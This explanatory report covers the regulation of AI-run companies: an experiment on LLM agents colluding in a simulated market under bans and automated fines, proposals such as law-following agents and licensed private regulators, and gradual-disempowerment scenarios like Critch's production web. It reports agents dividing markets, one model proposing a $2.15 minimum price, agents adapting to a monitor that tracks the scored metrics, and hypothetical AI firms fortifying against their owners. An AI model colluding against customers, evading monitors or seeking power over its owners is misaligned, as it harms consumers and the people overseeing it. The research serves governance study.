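- With a written ban, their instructions prohibited coordinating output, leaving products to the other company and restricting supply to raise prices. The text warned that somebody might be monitoring them, but nobody enforced it.
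- With outside enforcement, ordinary software watched the market for signs of collusion and punished them. The first step was a warning. Fines followed, at 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit and at least $200, and a persistent offender could lose several rounds of production. Every action went into a permanent log, and each agent received a notice about its own status, its rival's, and how to get back into good standing.

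The researchers measured how far the companies divided the market between them. Some specialisation is normal even when companies compete. In the published template for the agents' instructions, the first company can make product A for $40 and product B for $50. If its rival has the opposite costs and both compete, each supplies about 64% of the product it makes more cheaply. The researchers therefore counted only specialisation and concentration beyond the competitive level, and sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). For a run to reach tier 4 on specialisation alone, a company's output has to be more than two and a half times as lopsided as it would be under competition.

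| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate (tier 2) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong (tier 3) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings, while the ban had mixed effects.

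| Pairing | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The threat of a fine alone did not make the agents comply. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first action came in about the fifth round on average.

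The result is less impressive than it looks because the software monitored nearly the same things that the researchers used to measure success. Agents that were fined for specialising learned to specialise less, and the researchers counted this as less collusion. The study doesn't report whether customers paid lower prices, and they might not have. It builds on an experiment by Lin and co-authors in which companies often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With that experiment's demand curve and the costs above, the price would be $57.50, compared with $63.33 if the companies competed without dividing the market. Penalising innocent specialisation could also raise costs.

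The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the fines, because in every round the notices told the agents to diversify, which is more specific advice than the ban gave them. Runs with notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

The ban's weak effect suggests that a regulator shouldn't accept a rule in an agent's instructions as proof that a company tried to comply. The ban seems to have helped with Grok, though with 15 runs per pairing that could be partly chance. It might work better with stronger models, because the models tested were small and Opus 5.5 later refused to collude in the Arena without any such rule.

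Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also state a condition for penalties to deter collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the cost of the penalty. If collusion adds $300 in profit and the chance of a penalty is 20%, the penalty must be at least $1,500 to deter it. The same arithmetic applies to California's new fines. A fine of twice the gain deters a company only if it expects at least a 50% chance of paying, unless private lawsuits add to the amount it would owe. Silent collusion is legal, so it carries no chance of a fine.

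### Obedient agents, private regulators and trading halts

Other proposals would supervise agents more broadly, and they differ in who acts, on what evidence and with what sanction.

| Tool | Who acts | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel law | Authorities and customers | Messages or other proof of coordination | Fines, damages and, for people, prison |
| Hartline's audit | A regulator | Prices, sales and costs | Not yet settled |
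| Automatic enforcement | Whoever runs the market | Output and market shares | Warnings, fines and suspension |
| Law-following agents | The agent itself | Whatever the agent knows | It refuses to act |
| Licensed private regulators | A private firm under government supervision | Whatever the licence lets it inspect | Loss of the right to operate |
| Trading halts | An exchange or payment service | A sudden change in prices or payments | A pause for everyone |

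Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued in 2025 that developers should build AI agents to obey the law even when their principals want them to break it. They proposed that the law place duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons. The main advantage is that such an agent would refuse to break the law even in conversations no regulator will ever see. For example, nobody would have needed to find the email if GPT-5.6 Sol had refused to propose $2.15.

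However, an agent can only obey the law as it understands it. In the Arena, Opus 5 cited the Sherman Act as an objection to minimum prices just after making a proposal that could break the same law. An agent that always obeyed the law could still charge high prices without communicating with competitors, since that is legal. An owner who wants a cartel can choose a model less likely to obey the law, unless the law requires companies to use obedient models and somebody checks that they do.

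Licensed private regulators could supervise automated companies. In a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments set the results they want and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. For automated companies, a government might limit the share of sellers that fail a pricing audit and let the private regulators decide how to meet that limit. These regulators could probably afford technical staff that a public agency could not.

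The weakness is that companies would choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies, which earn their fees from the firms whose debt they rate, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. The government would have to repeat some of the audits itself and withdraw the licences of regulators that missed too much, so it would still need its own experts. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should license agents. They also suggest that some agents might have to trade only on approved platforms, which would make it much easier to collect the records an audit needs.

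Trading halts are meant to limit sudden crashes. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and cite research suggesting that automated trading probably made the crash worse. A five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges now suspend all trading for 15 minutes if the main index drops by 7%.

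Software can impose a trading halt instantly because nobody has to prove wrongdoing first. A halt would be useful if thousands of purchasing agents built on the same model all cancelled their orders at once, but it would do nothing about a cartel, whose prices tend to be stable. Traders who see a halt coming may also rush to sell before it starts. Companies that trade by email and pay through several services have no central exchange that could stop them. A payment service could freeze its own transfers, but it would need a way to let urgent payments through, such as a hospital's payment for medicine.

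## What happens if automated companies mostly serve one another

Competition law and liability rules deal with companies that harm particular customers or bystanders. Some researchers worry more broadly that the economy could grow for decades while people get less and less out of it, even if no AI tries to seize power. This could happen if automated companies buy their computing power, parts and legal work from one another and sell most of what they make to one another.

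### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described the best-known version in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls it the "production web", and it develops in six steps:

1. Technology companies sell assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly.
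2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade with each other. They include mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories that can make almost anything, so together they need nothing from outside.
4. They replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the paper trail.
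5. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
6. When people finally agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes the details. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, but countries with strict rules relax them because business moves elsewhere. In the fastest variant, software-run organisations keep the public happy with free houses and start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year. Every variant ends the same way because the cause is competitive pressure, regardless of who takes which step. Critch compares this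 process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up. Correcting or closing a single company would achieve little, because another would take over its business.

Step 6 is the hardest to believe, because a company loyal to its shareholders would not let them run out of water. One answer is that each board gradually stops checking what its AI chief executive does, since the meetings slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them kept meeting, but none wants its company to be the only slow one, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. This explains why boards might stop paying attention, but not why they couldn't start again once wells began to run dry. For that, the story has to assume that companies have fortified their facilities against their own owners, which looks much like seeking power.

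### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general reason why people might be unable to step in. People influence an economy explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need them. A company that mistreats its staff loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens loses taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, this implicit influence disappears without anyone choosing to remove it.

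Most people also rely on wages to pay for what they buy. In the United States, household spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP, and more than half of national income goes to workers. If wages shrank, companies that sell to households would lose customers, and companies that sell to other companies would grow relative to them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if, for example, companies outbid people for land and electricity.

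*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI models process, suggests that a government living on taxes from AI companies might behave like one living on oil, with less reason to look after its citizens. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. That supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on workers.

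### Heavy trade between companies is normal

Ordinary companies also trade a lot with each other, though such trade is part of why the production web sounds alarming. Suppose a farm sells wheat to a mill for $1, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $2, and the bakery sells bread to a family for $4. Of the three companies' $7 in total revenue, $3 comes from other companies, even though all of their work goes into the family's bread.

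The $4 is final demand, which means spending on goods for use or investment, as opposed to goods that a company buys to make other goods for sale. Let F be final demand, R the total revenue of all companies, and s the share of revenue that companies spend on inputs from each other. Every dollar of revenue comes either from final demand or from another company's purchase of inputs:

R = F + sR

so R = F/(1 − s). In the bread example s is 3/7, and 4/(1 − 3/7) is indeed 7.

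| s | Total revenue for every $100 of final demand |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | $133 |
| 0.5 | $200 |
| 0.75 | $400 |
| 0.9 | $1,000 |

In the United States, total revenue in this sense is a little under twice GDP. If AI made contracts cheaper and companies specialised more, s might rise to 0.9. Nine-tenths of all sales would then be between companies, but people could still get the same goods as before.

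A low s isn't reassuring either. If all the companies in Critch's story merged into one, s would be zero because they would no longer trade with each other, but the merged company could still use its whole output to build more factories. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether automated companies serve people from how much they trade with each other.

### Where final demand comes from

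The worry would be justified only if final demand came from something other than people's wishes. This is possible because economists count investment as final demand, so a robot that a company buys to use for years counts in the same way as a family's groceries. Most investment today eventually produces goods that people buy, but a factory could also make parts for other factories indefinitely.

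Suppose final demand is 100, of which people's consumption is 70. Final demand then grows by 10% a year, mostly through investment, while people's consumption grows by 2% a year.

| | Now | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand | 100 | 1,745 |
| People's consumption | 70 | 127 |
| People's share | 70% | 7% |

People would be 81% better off than before but would have lost most of their share of the economy. This is the mildest form of relative disempowerment, and many people would be glad to accept it. Whether they should depends on who decides how the other 93% of the economy is used.

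*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how such growth could finance itself. It treats AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of employees but which people can own and accumulate like machinery. Savings from the income of capital and artificial labour pay for more of both, so growth no longer depends on what workers earn or save. But somebody still receives that income and chooses how much to spend. If the owners prefer to save for their grandchildren, investment can stay very high for a long time and still serve people.

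Competition might take that choice away from them. Suppose one company reinvests all its profit and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same size pays a tenth of its profit to its owners and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second. If they grew by 100% and 90% a year instead, the first would be 13 times as large. Paying owners is therefore a small handicap at today's growth rates but a serious one in an economy that doubles every year. Even then, the smaller company would keep growing and paying its owners unless the larger one could take away something it needed, such as electricity.

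### Whether owning the companies is enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies. If AI agents earn nothing, all the income goes to people. If the agents did earn wages, competition from copies would probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't force anyone to give AI property of its own, because an owner can let an AI invest as fast as it likes, without supervision, and keep the legal title.

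On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful. The essay's author guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The author also thinks that keeping decisions from well-aligned AI could be a mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

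However, people can own every company in an economy and still end up with nothing, at least in theory. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows this in a model where consumers own all the firms. Each firm runs one machine, whose software divides its output between new machines and goods for people. An efficient machine might produce two units, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. If a small copying error creates a machine that puts 1.01 units into new machines and leaves 0.99 for people, that machine multiplies 1% faster, and its copies inherit the error.

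If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for the faulty machines, firms would use them less, and the fault would die out. But buyers who see only an imperfect signal of what a machine does can hardly tell 1.01 from 1. Halving the fault halves its copying advantage but cuts the drop in price to about a quarter of what it was, so a small enough fault always spreads, and the next one builds on it. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfect signal, however accurate, in the only stable outcome the machines make nothing but machines and human consumption is zero.

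This supplies the missing premise, since investment takes over final demand without any owner wanting it to. But the proof doesn't show when this would happen. If prices did nothing to slow its spread, a fault with a 1% advantage would need about 926 generations to go from one machine in 10,000 to half of them. That would take nine centuries with a new generation every year, but less than six weeks with software that copied itself every hour.

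People in the model can also only buy, sell and consume. National statistics measure consumption directly, so real owners could notice that the economy was producing more machines and less food, even if they couldn't tell which machines were at fault. They could then demand inspections or pass a law. Ely and Szentes show that prices alone would not protect people, which is a good argument for audits but a weak reason to expect zero consumption.

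A more practical problem is that most people own very little, and for someone with no shares, it makes little difference whether AI or a few thousand billionaires direct the economy. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. *Capital in the 22nd Century* adds that returns are moving to private markets, where ordinary pension savers often can't invest.

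Owners can also lose their position without losing their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the feudal aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth before the Industrial Revolution but lost ground to people who built new kinds of business. Similarly, Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Neither comparison fits very well, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and English kings lost their power largely through a civil war and a revolution, which were obvious at the time. An owner who could ask a truthful AI adviser what was happening would also be much better informed than an aristocrat in 1800.

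### Taxes and votes

Governments could redirect the income instead of relying on people's shares. Growiec and colleagues survey proposals including taxes on computing power, robots, tokens, land and wealth. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce resource will be the hardware it runs on, such as chips and robots, because software is easy to copy. Most income would then go to the hardware's owners. They therefore favour giving everyone a share of the capital, or paying everyone a basic income out of taxes on it.

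If automated companies in a country with 50 million adults made $1 trillion in profit, a 30% tax would pay each adult $6,000 a year. But Growiec and colleagues also point out that, for a country's people, it makes no difference whether income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI. Countries that own few AI companies could therefore suffer something like disempowerment even if every company faithfully served its foreign shareholders. These countries would need to tax profits where companies earn them, which would give mobile companies a reason to threaten to leave.

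*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners. It responds to fears of human disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a state has less reason to respect its citizens' votes when it no longer needs their work. The example of pensioners suggests that this goes too far, since they do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who fund their pensions and hope to receive pensions themselves. No country has tested whether a democracy stays responsive to its citizens when almost nobody works.

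Redistribution would also make people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives on a basic income or dividends has nothing to fall back on if a government stops the payments or fails to protect their property. Owning capital directly is somewhat safer than receiving an income that each new government can cut, so giving everyone a share of the capital looks like the better policy, provided that people can't sell it too easily.

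### How quickly this could happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what is technically possible. If this is right, Critch's second step, in which nearly every firm automates or falls behind, could take a generation or more, giving people time to see what was going wrong.

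People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, form movements and change course, and some countries would do so sooner than others. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when a rumour brings down a healthy bank because its customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI may cause upheaval before the technology does. That would make a gradual, unnoticed loss of human influence less likely, but it could also do a lot of damage.

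Slow change is only weakly reassuring, because the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself slow. If wages and public influence decline a little every year, no single year looks like an emergency. New companies can also avoid much of the delay. An old insurer may need twenty years to reorganise its departments, but a new automated insurer would have none to reorganise. It would still need a licence, so the remaining delays are largely ones that governments control, and countries competing for business have a reason to shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform.

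### When many companies make the same mistake

Automated companies could also do great harm within hours, even while their owners were still firmly in charge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 paper by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, classifies such failures by the agents' objectives.

| Failure | What happens | Example with automated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible aims fail to work together | Suppliers go bankrupt because their orders and deliveries don't match |
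| Conflict | Agents with different aims harm each other | Two agents each demand 60% of the gain, and the deal collapses |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate against somebody else's interests | Rivals agree on a minimum price of $2.15 |

Hammond and his co-authors also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Some agents know things that others don't, agents may be unable to make believable promises, and their reactions to one another can spiral out of control. A group of agents can also develop goals or abilities that no single member has, and it gives attackers more ways in. The remaining two factors are selection pressures and network effects. The production web is mainly a case of selection pressure, since companies that keep people involved lose business. Identical mistakes fall under network effects, because many companies depend on the same few models.

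Copies of a model make poor checks on each other. Suppose an agent misses one forged invoice in ten. If three agents checked every invoice and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one forgery in a thousand. Three copies that made the same mistakes would still miss one in ten. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that such a failure is hard to notice, because the agents all agree with high confidence, which looks like confirmation.

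Using different models only partly protects companies from making the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have produced a match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A company that hires a supplier with another model for a second opinion will therefore get a less independent one than it expects.

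Agents can also converge after they start to interact. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of language models developed strong collective biases even though the individual models had none, and another in which unsure agents switched to the choices of more confident peers. An auditor who tested each company's agent separately would miss both effects. But these experiments were simple, and it is unclear how strong the effects would be among companies that lose money when they are wrong.

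The flash crash of May 2010 is the best precedent for automated traders making a sudden fall worse. According to the official American investigation, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fund's program responded to the heavy trading by selling faster.

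For a few seconds, those traders did what critics fear from the production web, trading rapidly with each other while hardly any outside buyers took part. They did not all run the same program, so a variety of models would not rule out a similar crash. The sale turned into a crash because each program responded to the others faster than people could.

Share prices soon recovered, and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. A crash among companies that make and deliver things would be harder to undo. If thousands of purchasing agents misread the same news and cancelled their orders for a chemical, its makers might shut down their plants, and a plant can take days to restart. Hospitals that needed the chemical would have to wait, even if every agent corrected its mistake within the hour.

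Companies have little reason to prevent this on their own. A company that chooses a slightly worse model to be different suffers the whole disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. *A brief history of the automated corporation* imagines that by 2041 some governments support a variety of management software for this reason, while other countries rely on one or two systems. Insurers could also encourage variety by charging more to companies that run on the most common model.
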